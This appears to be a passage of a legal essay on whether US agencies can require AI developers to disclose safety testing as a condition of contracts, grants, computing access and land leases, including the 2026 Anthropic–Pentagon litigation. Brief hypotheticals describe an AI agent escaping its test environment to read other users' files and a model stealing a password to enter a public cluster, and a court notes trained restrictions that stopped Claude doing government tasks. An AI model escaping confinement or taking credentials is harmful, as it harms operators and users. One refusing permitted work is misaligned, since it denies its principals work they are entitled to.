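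A condition requiring the developer to state that advanced AI poses catastrophic risk is the easiest to decide under the majority's test, which forbids it. The developer would have to adopt a contested opinion as its own and could not honestly take another position elsewhere. Even a developer that already held the view could object, because it would lose the contract if it changed its mind.

Scalia would probably have rejected the statement too in a contract for a benefits chatbot, as he rejected an anti-prostitution pledge for defence contractors. But he doubted that a condition in a minor program would be unconstitutional, even if it were irrelevant to the program. If the contract were for a public campaign about AI risk, Scalia would have let the agency hire only companies that believed in the campaign, but Roberts's majority opinion would not. Under the majority's test, the agency could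 pay a developer to write a leaflet warning of catastrophe, because the leaflet would carry the government's message, but it could not make the developer adopt that message as company policy.

### The climate-disclosure proposal

The federal government has tried before to write a company-wide disclosure duty into its contracts. On November 14, 2022, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA proposed that large contractors report their greenhouse-gas emissions. The proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2022), sorted contractors by how much federal business they had won in the previous year.

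About 4,400 companies with between $7.5 million and $50 million would have had to report the total emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought. Most of the roughly 1,350 companies with more than $50 million would also have had to estimate emissions by their suppliers and customers, describe the risks that climate change posed to their business, and answer a questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit group, on a public website. They would have had to set targets for cutting emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement and get them approved by a private partnership called the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). Small businesses and non-profit groups in this tier would have had to report only the basic totals, and universities would have been exempt.

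These duties covered the whole company, including work unrelated to any federal contract. A contracting officer would have presumed a noncompliant company to be "nonresponsible", which in procurement law means unfit to receive a contract. The company could overcome the presumption only by showing that the cause was beyond its control, documenting substantial efforts to comply, and publicly promising to comply within a year.

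As buyers, the agencies had one reason for the rule, which was to find out which suppliers were vulnerable after a storm in 2012 disrupted fuel supplies in the north-east while agencies were delivering disaster relief. They also had wider aims. They wrote that government purchasing can "shift markets", and that suppliers would learn from the rule that disclosure could be "a matter of social license to operate". They conceded that disclosure does not itself reduce emissions, but hoped that public scrutiny would prompt companies to act.

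Business groups quoted these passages in their objections to the rule. Durbin (2023), in comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the rule would force contractors into a political debate and use public stigma to change their behaviour. He relied on the conflict minerals decision, in which the D.C. Circuit objected to disclosure for that purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2023) argued that contractors have the same First Amendment rights as everyone else. Broggi cited *Alliance for Open Society* and *Rung*, and described the reports as a confession of responsibility for a global problem.

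The word "confession" suits the targets better than it suits an emissions figure in tonnes. A company that published an approved target would have committed itself to a policy goal, which is closer to the 2013 pledge than any measurement is. Durbin also found a problem in SBTi's rules, which restricted what companies with approved targets could say about their own progress. For example, a company could not claim net-zero emissions if the claim left out its suppliers and customers. An AI contract could create the same problem if it required approval from an outside evaluator that controlled how developers described their results.

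The agencies withdrew the proposal on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. They explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) that they lacked the time to finish it, given the volume of comments, and that industry practice and other governments' rules were still changing. They did not mention the First Amendment, and no court reviewed the rule, so the withdrawal does not show that the speech objections were right.

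The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's emissions laws, reported by Morrison Foerster, suggests which parts of the rule a court might have upheld. Smaller contractors would have reported only the kind of emissions totals that the judges let California require. Larger ones would also have had to report on their suppliers' and customers' emissions and on financial risk from climate change, and the judges thought requiring either kind of report was probably unconstitutional. If the government can order companies to report the basic totals, it can also require them from its contractors, even though the totals cover work outside the contract. For AI, the comparison suggests that asking every vendor for a count of serious incidents would be legally safer than asking it to publish an essay on the dangers of its technology.

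### Scoring disclosure when comparing bids

An agency could also reward disclosure without requiring it. For example, it might award up to ten of 100 evaluation points for safety documentation. A developer that kept its test results private would lose those points but could still win on price or quality. The climate rule, by contrast, would normally have excluded a company that didn't disclose.

The closest precedent concerns federal arts funding. In 1989 members of Congress were angry that federal grants had supported an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of them homoerotic, and the work of Andres Serrano, who had photographed a crucifix in urine. Congress barred the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) from funding work the agency considered obscene, and the NEA made grantees certify that they would comply. A district judge struck down the certification as too vague.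 In 1990 Congress took a milder approach, telling the NEA to judge applications on artistic merit but also to weigh "general standards of decency" and respect for what different Americans believe.

Four performance artists challenged the new clause, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), with only Justice David Souter dissenting. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the clause did not rule out any project or say how much weight decency should carry. The NEA had to reject most applications anyway, including many good ones. In a part of the opinion that five justices joined, she wrote that government may award competitive funding by criteria that it could not use to regulate speech directly. The Court was also more tolerant of vague criteria when the government acts "as patron rather than sovereign".

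*Finley* should protect an agency that awards points for complete test results, clear methods and prompt incident reports. These criteria are less subjective than decency and favour no opinion. However, the artists challenged only the law's wording, and O'Connor warned that the Court would view the case differently if the NEA used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views. An agency that gave points to developers for calling AI catastrophic, or for calling such fears exaggerated, would invite a challenge on that ground.

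Such a criterion might be unconstitutional even if it carried little weight. Scalia agreed with the result in *Finley* but thought O'Connor had misdescribed the law. He wrote that applicants who showed less respect for public values had a smaller chance of a grant, and that this was viewpoint discrimination even if it did not decide every case. He compared it to a five-point handicap for black applicants for government jobs, which would be race discrimination even if some of them were hired. Scalia still agreed that the law should be upheld because he thought viewpoint discrimination in funding was constitutional. For a judge who disagrees with him on that, his comparison is a strong argument against scoring beliefs at all.

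In the 2013 decision, Roberts distinguished choosing a recipient from controlling it afterwards, and said that the effects of the pledge "go beyond selection". An agency that only reads and scores a developer's disclosures is therefore legally safer, because it is closer to just choosing a recipient. But those disclosures describe the model at one point in time, and it may change many times during a three-year contract. If the developer wins points by promising quarterly incident reports, the agency will want to write the promise into the contract so that it can enforce it. The promise then becomes an ongoing duty, although it might help the agency in court that the developer proposed it.

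The agency could write continuing disclosure duties into the contract when they concern the purchased model, where the law is most favourable, and award points for disclosures about the rest of the company, such as a published safety framework. A developer that objected to publishing could still compete. But if the points were so numerous that no bidder could win without disclosing, disclosure would effectively be a requirement.

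Scoring also requires staff who can tell a good disclosure from one that is merely well written. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined completed copies of the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet and reports that agencies are struggling to interpret vendors' answers. Evaluators who have this difficulty may reward the vendor with the best writers. Agencies could reduce the problem by scoring specific items, such as whether a vendor gives the model version, the test conditions and the failure rate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already provides a structure for this. Some developers told its researchers that they had taken part because customers wanted to understand their products, and others said they gave customers more information than they published. Developers evidently respond to buyers' interest in disclosure even when no contract requires it.

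## Grants, federal land and public computing in exchange for disclosure

When the government funds AI research, it usually receives no product to assess. An agency that buys a chatbot can argue that it needs test results to use the chatbot safely, but an agency that pays a university to study chatbots may never use one. Under federal law, agencies use procurement contracts when they mainly want goods or services for themselves, and grants when they mainly want to support someone else's work for a public purpose.

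A funder therefore has to define its program by the work it pays for. The application, budget and agreed milestones usually describe that work in some detail, which gives a judge more information than a broadly worded software contract would. A funder can also justify requiring publication more easily than a buyer can, because research agencies often pay for studies so that other people can read them.

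Since January 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing any scientific data their research will produce. The approved plan becomes a term of the award. The policy covers the data that other scientists would need to check the findings. Researchers can propose limits on sharing, for example to protect patients' privacy.

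The NIH policy stays inside the program because it applies only to research that NIH funds. A scientist who runs a second study with a charity's money doesn't have to give NIH the data from that study, and nobody has to endorse NIH's views on medicine. By the same reasoning, an agency that paid a laboratory to train an AI model could require the model's test results, including the failures. The agency would probably want to receive some results in confidence, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous.

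### The National AI Research Resource

Free computing time is a form of grant. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets and AI models supplied by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates it and launched a pilot in 2024, which NSF says has supported more than 800 research projects. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

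Universities, non-profit groups and public bodies in the United States can apply. So can startups and small businesses that already hold federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Large AI developers take part mainly as donors. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are listed among the companies offering access to models.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main terms for applicants. A project must involve AI and use its allocation within twelve months. Its leader must report on progress and make the research products openly available. These terms include no separate duty to report dangerous capabilities or incidents.

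The openness term will still produce safety information when safety is the subject of the research. For example, a team that uses its allocation to measure how easily people can trick a chatbot has to share its findings. But if a team training a model to read medical scans notices that the model reveals patients' details, it might not consider that discovery a research product. The program could close this gap by requiring every team that trains a model to include known failures in its progress reports. This duty would cover only work done with the allocation, so *Alliance for Open Society* should allow it.

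NAIRR projects can also produce information about the leading developers' models. Dahan and colleagues list "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as a suitable project. The developer has no compelled-speech claim in that case, because an outside researcher discloses the information voluntarily. But the committee that matches projects to resources includes representatives of every provider, and applicants can ask to stay hidden from the private partners only if they request government-funded resources alone. A researcher who wants to use donated credits to look for faults in a company's model may therefore have to show the company the proposal first.

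### CalCompute

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and includes a plan for a public computing cluster called "CalCompute". A consortium of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and the technology field is to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group that supports the plan, says the cluster is for startups, researchers and entrepreneurs.

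CalCompute has no conditions yet because it has no users. The section of SB 53 that creates it takes effect only if the state provides funding. According to an undated page from the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, nobody had appointed the consortium, and appointments depended on an appropriation. The consortium's design report is due by January 1, 2027, and the state's official tracking page, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists none as filed.

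The consortium has to recommend who may use the cluster and on what terms, so it could propose a safety condition from the start. SB 53 requires the design to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which would help the state argue that safety reporting belongs in the program. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" would be a poor basis for that reporting at a research cluster, because it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a student's agent escaped its test environment and read other users' files, the incident would probably not qualify, though the operators would want to know about it.

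### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science by connecting the department's supercomputers, data and laboratories with AI models. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) describe the platform as a tool for the department and all the mission's partners. The department has signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*).

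Teams that win Genesis funding sign a detailed agreement, which the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) classifies as something other than a procurement, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. The label should not matter to a judge, since the rule in *Perry* covers many kinds of benefits. The agreement is relevant to safety because one of its stated purposes is to develop and deploy "self-improving AI models".

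The department pays a Genesis team by milestone or reimburses its costs. Under milestone payment, it pays only after accepting the work and receiving the required reports. It publishes the project's scientific and technical reports online, except for patentable material and certain protected data. As in the NIH arrangement, the public can read the results it paid for. The agreement's reporting article does not mention dangerous capabilities or AI incidents. It leaves the details to a checklist attached to each agreement, which would be the natural place to require reporting of such capabilities and incidents.

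The department asks for much more information about foreign influence. Team members have to disclose their other funding and foreign connections, and update those disclosures within 15 business days of a change. The department wants advance notice of changes involving certain countries that the government considers a threat. It can withhold or take back a payment when it finds a serious risk that the team can't reduce enough, and the team cannot appeal the review decision. The same process could handle reports of a newly discovered dangerous capability, which suggests that a safety duty would be practical to administer.

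Another term protects employees and contractors who might report problems at their company. A funded team may not make them sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Confidentiality agreements used in the funded work must also state that they leave existing whistleblower rights intact, including rights to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The term creates no new rights, so it will do little for an employee whose concern falls outside existing law, but it makes some disclosure possible without requiring the company to say anything about its models.

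### Leasing federal land for data centres

The clearest federal attempt to exchange a benefit for model testing came in President Biden's last week in office. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres for training frontier models. The companies would get suitable sites and help with permits, but would pay all the costs, including fair market value for the land.

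All applicants, including unsuccessful ones, would have had to disclose some of their plans to the government. Each proposal was to describe the frontier training planned for the site and the measures for securing the laboratory. The departments would then have weighed those measures, along with finance, energy use and other factors, when choosing among applicants.

The order instructed the departments to add several other commitments to the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed. Lessees would follow federal standards for protecting buildings, equipment and data, including model weights, and report investors' involvement where it could affect national security. They would also sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on the risks of their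 models. Another commitment covered recurring assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites.

The testing promise covered only models that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work done there. It would also cover a model trained elsewhere if the company later ran it in the federal data centre.

The government would have had a good argument that this promise fell within the program, because the order described the sites as a way to build AI safely for national security. A landlord also has an ordinary interest in what tenants do on its land. Much of the promise concerned access for testers rather than speech by the company, and none of the lease terms described above required a company to publish its results. Still, a commitment to "facilitate" evaluations is vague, and a company could have signed the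 memorandum and then argued for months about which tests to allow.

The idea was never really tried. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which is mainly about faster permits for data centres. The Energy and Defense Departments are no longer instructed to include a testing promise in leases, although either could still try to negotiate one.

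### Testing agreements without money

The AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers.

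The developers give CAISI access to their models, often before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that they frequently supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. This is better access than an agency gets under GSA's contract clause, because testers can learn what the model can do if someone bypasses its filters.

In return, developers get expert testing they would struggle to buy. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. A company whose staff lack security clearances can't easily judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is accurate. CAISI's findings can also help a developer fix a model before selling it.

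By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were not yet publicly available. NIST's announcement gives that number but not the results, and describes no duty for either side to publish. The agreements therefore give the government information that no statute or purchase discussed so far clearly provides, but the public learns very little from them.

These agreements raise few First Amendment problems as long as a developer that refuses one loses only the testing. The government cannot test a model it does not have, so access to the model is part of the benefit. But because refusing has no other consequence, CAISI has no leverage over a developer that doesn't want its help. A developer can presumably offer the models it is proud of and delay the rest, unless its agreement rules this out.

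Trump's June 2026 order, with its voluntary 30-day window for early access, gives the government more of the initiative. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models, and that the National Security Agency decides which count as "covered frontier models". CIO Dive reports that the government will also seek early access for selected operators of critical infrastructure such as power or water systems. Those operators could prepare for a model that is good at hacking, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Because the measurements are classified, the public may not learn why the government wanted to see a particular model.

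### One model on public machines and ten on private ones

Suppose an American startup trains eleven models in a year. It trains one, a chemistry model, with free computing time on a public cluster, and the other ten on rented machines. The cluster's operator is considering two versions of a safety condition. The narrow version would require the startup to report test results and serious incidents for the chemistry model only, while the broad version would require this for all eleven.

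The narrow version is easy to defend because the government is paying to train the chemistry model and the reports describe the result. If the program exists to support open research, the operator can probably also require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details. The startup would not have to disclose anything about its other models.

The broad version is much closer to the broadcasting rule in *League of Women Voters*, which restricted how a station that took a small federal grant could use all its other money. Under *Rust*, the operator may set limits on the funded project, but ten of the eleven reports would concern the startup's other work, which the government did not fund.

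The operator could answer that computing time is fungible. If the startup would have trained the chemistry model anyway, each free hour leaves it a rented hour to use on its other models. Roberts rejected a similar argument in 2013 for lack of evidence. Evidence might be easier to find here, since computing bills show how many hours a company bought before and after an award. But programs such as NAIRR choose projects partly because those projects need the public resource. An operator that had certified the startup's need could hardly claim later that the startup would have trained the model without help.

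A better argument for requiring disclosure on more than one model is that the models may be related. The startup might use the chemistry model's answers to train two of the others, which could then inherit its knowledge of toxic compounds. A duty to report on those three models would cover what public support helped produce and leave the other eight outside the program. Executive Order 14141 similarly sought government access to "critical resources derivative of" models developed on federal sites.

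If one of the startup's private models, running as an agent, stole a password and entered the public cluster, the operator would need to know at once. A term requiring notice of any event that threatens the cluster should be valid whichever model caused it. It would not require disclosure about a private model that misbehaved only on private machines.

If the narrow version were worded to cover only the models that the startup stored or ran on the cluster, as the federal leases would have done, the startup could avoid reporting on its most dangerous model by keeping it elsewhere. That might protect the cluster, but the government would learn little about the model it had the most reason to ask about.

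The startup could also respond to the broad version by creating a separate company for the chemistry project, much as the group in *Regan* could split its lobbying from its other work. The separate company can truthfully report on its only model without making the parent company look hypocritical, which avoids the problem that affiliates caused in the 2013 case. An operator that allowed this arrangement would improve its chances in court but would get a report on one model instead of eleven.

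As with a contract, the broad version would still be valid if the government could order the same reports directly. A confidential count of incidents for all eleven models would have the best chance of being valid. The operator could also ask the startup to volunteer information about the other ten, without making any award depend on the answer.

### Who needs public computing

Leading developers have little reason to accept such conditions in return for computing time, because they already rent or own far more computing power than the public programs can offer. The federally supported clusters that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR had about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 and related Grace Hopper chips in January 2026, along with older hardware. xAI announced in 2024 that a single cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s. NAIRR also has to share its chips among hundreds of projects, and some of its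 other resources come from large companies whose models a government might want to investigate.

In the Genesis Mission, companies mostly provide computing to the government rather than receive it. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on July 22 that partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing, credits and access to AI models. A department that relies on a company's gifts is in a weak position to insist that the company disclose all its failures, because the company can take its credits elsewhere.

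Universities and small developers need publicly supplied computing, so conditions on it will mostly bind them. This limits the safety benefit, since the models they can afford to train are usually less capable than those of the leading companies. On some theories, the legal objection is also strongest for these developers. A university laboratory with no other source of computing fits Sullivan's concern about dependence on public money, and Epstein's about government monopolies, better than xAI does.

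The government has more to offer leading developers when it controls something they can't easily buy. CAISI's classified expertise is one example, and the Energy Department's scientific data may be another. Federal land, even at the full market price, could be valuable to a company struggling to find a site with enough electricity. A lease also lasts for years, and a company that has built a data centre on the land can't leave as easily as it can close a cloud account. A lease would therefore give the government a better chance to keep learning about a leading developer's models than free computing time would. But the developer would know this and would bargain over the testing terms before building.

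## When an AI company refuses a contract term: bargaining and retaliation

A developer that dislikes a disclosure term can refuse to sign, and the agency can then buy from someone else. If the term is constitutional, both sides are just bargaining. But officials might go further and cancel the developer's other contracts, tell other agencies to stop buying from it, or warn private customers against dealing with it. Taking such adverse action in response to the developer's protected speech is retaliation.

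Ending a single contract can be either bargaining or retaliation. An agency may drop a vendor because the product no longer meets its needs, or to punish the vendor's chief executive for criticising a cabinet secretary. The vendor loses the same money either way, so courts have to work out why officials acted. In 2026 two federal courts considered the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic and gave opposite answers.

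### Contractors who criticise their customers

The law on contractors' speech grew out of *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a schoolteacher. An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering after he wrote to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him. It weighed his interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Under this test, known as the *Pickering* balance, the government has more power over its employees' speech than over the public's.

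The Court extended the *Pickering* balance to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held 7–2 that he could sue, and that judges should adjust the balance to reflect the government's interests as a buyer of services. Umbehr had to show that his speech had motivated the commissioners to end the contract. They could still win by proving they would have ended it anyway.

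In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, which the Court decided the same day, a towing company's owner had refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign and had supported his opponent. The city stopped calling the company for work, and the Court let the company sue. The case is relevant to disclosure terms because the owner lost business partly for declining to express support, so the First Amendment can protect a contractor's refusal as well as its speech.

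Scalia dissented in both cases. He argued that American officials had always rewarded their supporters with contracts, and he worried about the number of lawsuits that would follow. The *Umbehr* majority limited its decision to companies that already had a commercial relationship with the government and left open whether a new bidder could sue. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the balancing test to a refusal to award contracts.

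A company that sues for retaliation has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. In the Ninth Circuit, the speech need only have been a "substantial motivating factor". The government then has to show that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

### The dispute over Claude

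US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

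That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

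Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI surveillance and weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. In private, he and Under Secretary Emil Michael kept exchanging draft language, and Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' work for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to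 reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3.

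Agencies that had no part in the dispute complied within days. The Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the State Department moved to end their use of Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it.

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes. The first, Section 3252, covers national security systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers instead to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in the federal district court in San Francisco.

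The early rulings also differed. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, which led Anthropic to file a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

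### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, rejecting the government's argument that statements connected to a contract negotiation were not protected speech. She cited a Supreme Court decision that treated a union's wage bargaining with the government as a matter of public concern. She thought Amodei was arguing about how the government should use powerful AI, a wider subject than one contract.

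Lin relied on the officials' own words to show that this speech had motivated them. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated March 2. In it, he argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

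The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin found this unconvincing because the department had accepted tighter restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic a security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. Lin concluded that the government had separate aims of reaching a deal in private and making an example of Anthropic in public.

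The judge held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply because the government had gone beyond its powers as a customer. Customers cancel contracts, but barring a company from every agency and telling its business partners to avoid it is closer to regulation, which the government does as a sovereign. The government's own lawyer conceded that the balance does not cover actions other than keeping or ending a contract.

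Lin then explained why balancing the interests would not have helped the government. She accepted that national security is a weighty interest, but officials had identified no evidence that Anthropic had interfered with military operations or planned to. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during combat, but by the summer the government no longer defended that claim. Anthropic had shown, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it. A permanent ban covering agencies with no security role was also far broader than the supposed risk required.

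She separately held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. This holding also matters for disclosure, because a hearing would have given the department the technical information it lacked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how its models work.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that excluding the company was a serious adverse action, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". Law professor Eugene Volokh excerpted the passage in Reason.

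Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual," relying mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department awarded it a large agreement in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Officials acted only when the company finally refused the term. Katsas thought "pungent" social media posts were seldom a sound basis for judging official action. In any case, he read Hegseth's post as a complaint about how Anthropic did business.

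The judges also gave more weight than Lin to the department's doubts about Claude. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Lin had found that an Anthropic executive's question started that dispute, and that Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

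Anthropic argued that the 2018 Act was aimed at hostile actors. Katsas rejected this, relying on dictionary definitions to read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes his conclusion that the law is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

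Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the First Amendment question. She thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law point to different threats.

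| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation | Exclusion from the Defense Department's supply chain under the 2018 Act |
| Was Anthropic's advocacy protected? | Yes | Yes |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
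| *Pickering* balance | Does not apply, and Anthropic would win under it | Not part of the reasoning on causation |
| Retaliation | Yes | No |

The two courts reviewed different actions under different statutes, so someone could accept much of both rulings. The Pentagon may have excluded Claude from its own systems because of the contract, and the wider measures may have been punishment. But Lin also found the Pentagon's designation retaliatory, and she and Katsas drew opposite conclusions from the same posts and dates.

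Hegseth's threat supports Katsas's reading in one important respect. He made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made it conditional on Anthropic accepting the term rather than promising to stop criticising him. Lin's reading better explains why the response was so broad. A customer who can't agree terms with a supplier does not usually tell everyone else to stop trading with it, and the military's wish for an unrestricted model does not explain why the Treasury needed to give up Claude.

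On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), which predicted that the full court would grant it because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

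### Refusing a disclosure term

Anthropic refused to allow two government uses of its product. Neither court considered a company that had refused to provide information. Suppose the Defense Department wants to buy a model and asks its developer for the results of dangerous-capability tests. The developer refuses because it fears a leak, and says publicly that the department can't keep secrets.

Under either ruling, the department can buy a different model. Lin's March injunction expressly allowed it to stop using Claude and move to other providers by lawful means. But unlike Anthropic, the developer could argue that the officials had punished protected speech even if their motive was the one Katsas described, because the First Amendment also protects silence.

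That argument can't always succeed, or a vendor could sue whenever it lost a sale for leaving part of a bid form blank. Whether it succeeds would probably depend on whether the term was valid under *Alliance for Open Society*. A request for the purchased model's test results is normally valid, so a developer that refused would lose the sale and have no good claim.

Excluding a developer from every agency would be much harder to defend under Lin's ruling, especially if officials announced it while attacking the developer's public statements. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, so an order to stop buying from a company is not automatically unlawful. The government would be safer applying one disclosure term to all vendors. A developer that always refused it would lose its federal sales without any official singling it out, though each agency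 would still need a term that fitted what it was buying.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives officials a stronger tool, but they may not be able to use it to force disclosure. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use, and withholding a test report does not change how the model works. The department could argue that it can't rule out hidden restrictions without the report, and the majority accepted uncertainty about Claude's performance as part of the case for excluding it. At the oral argument, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the Act also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and an agency can often test a model itself.

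A ban that reached the developer's other customers would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Lin held that Section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth's order to the military's suppliers. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers had already retreated from the order in court, saying defence contractors could keep using Claude on work for other customers. Exclusion under the 2018 Act is narrower. It can bar a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts, but it does not stop a bank from buying the same model.

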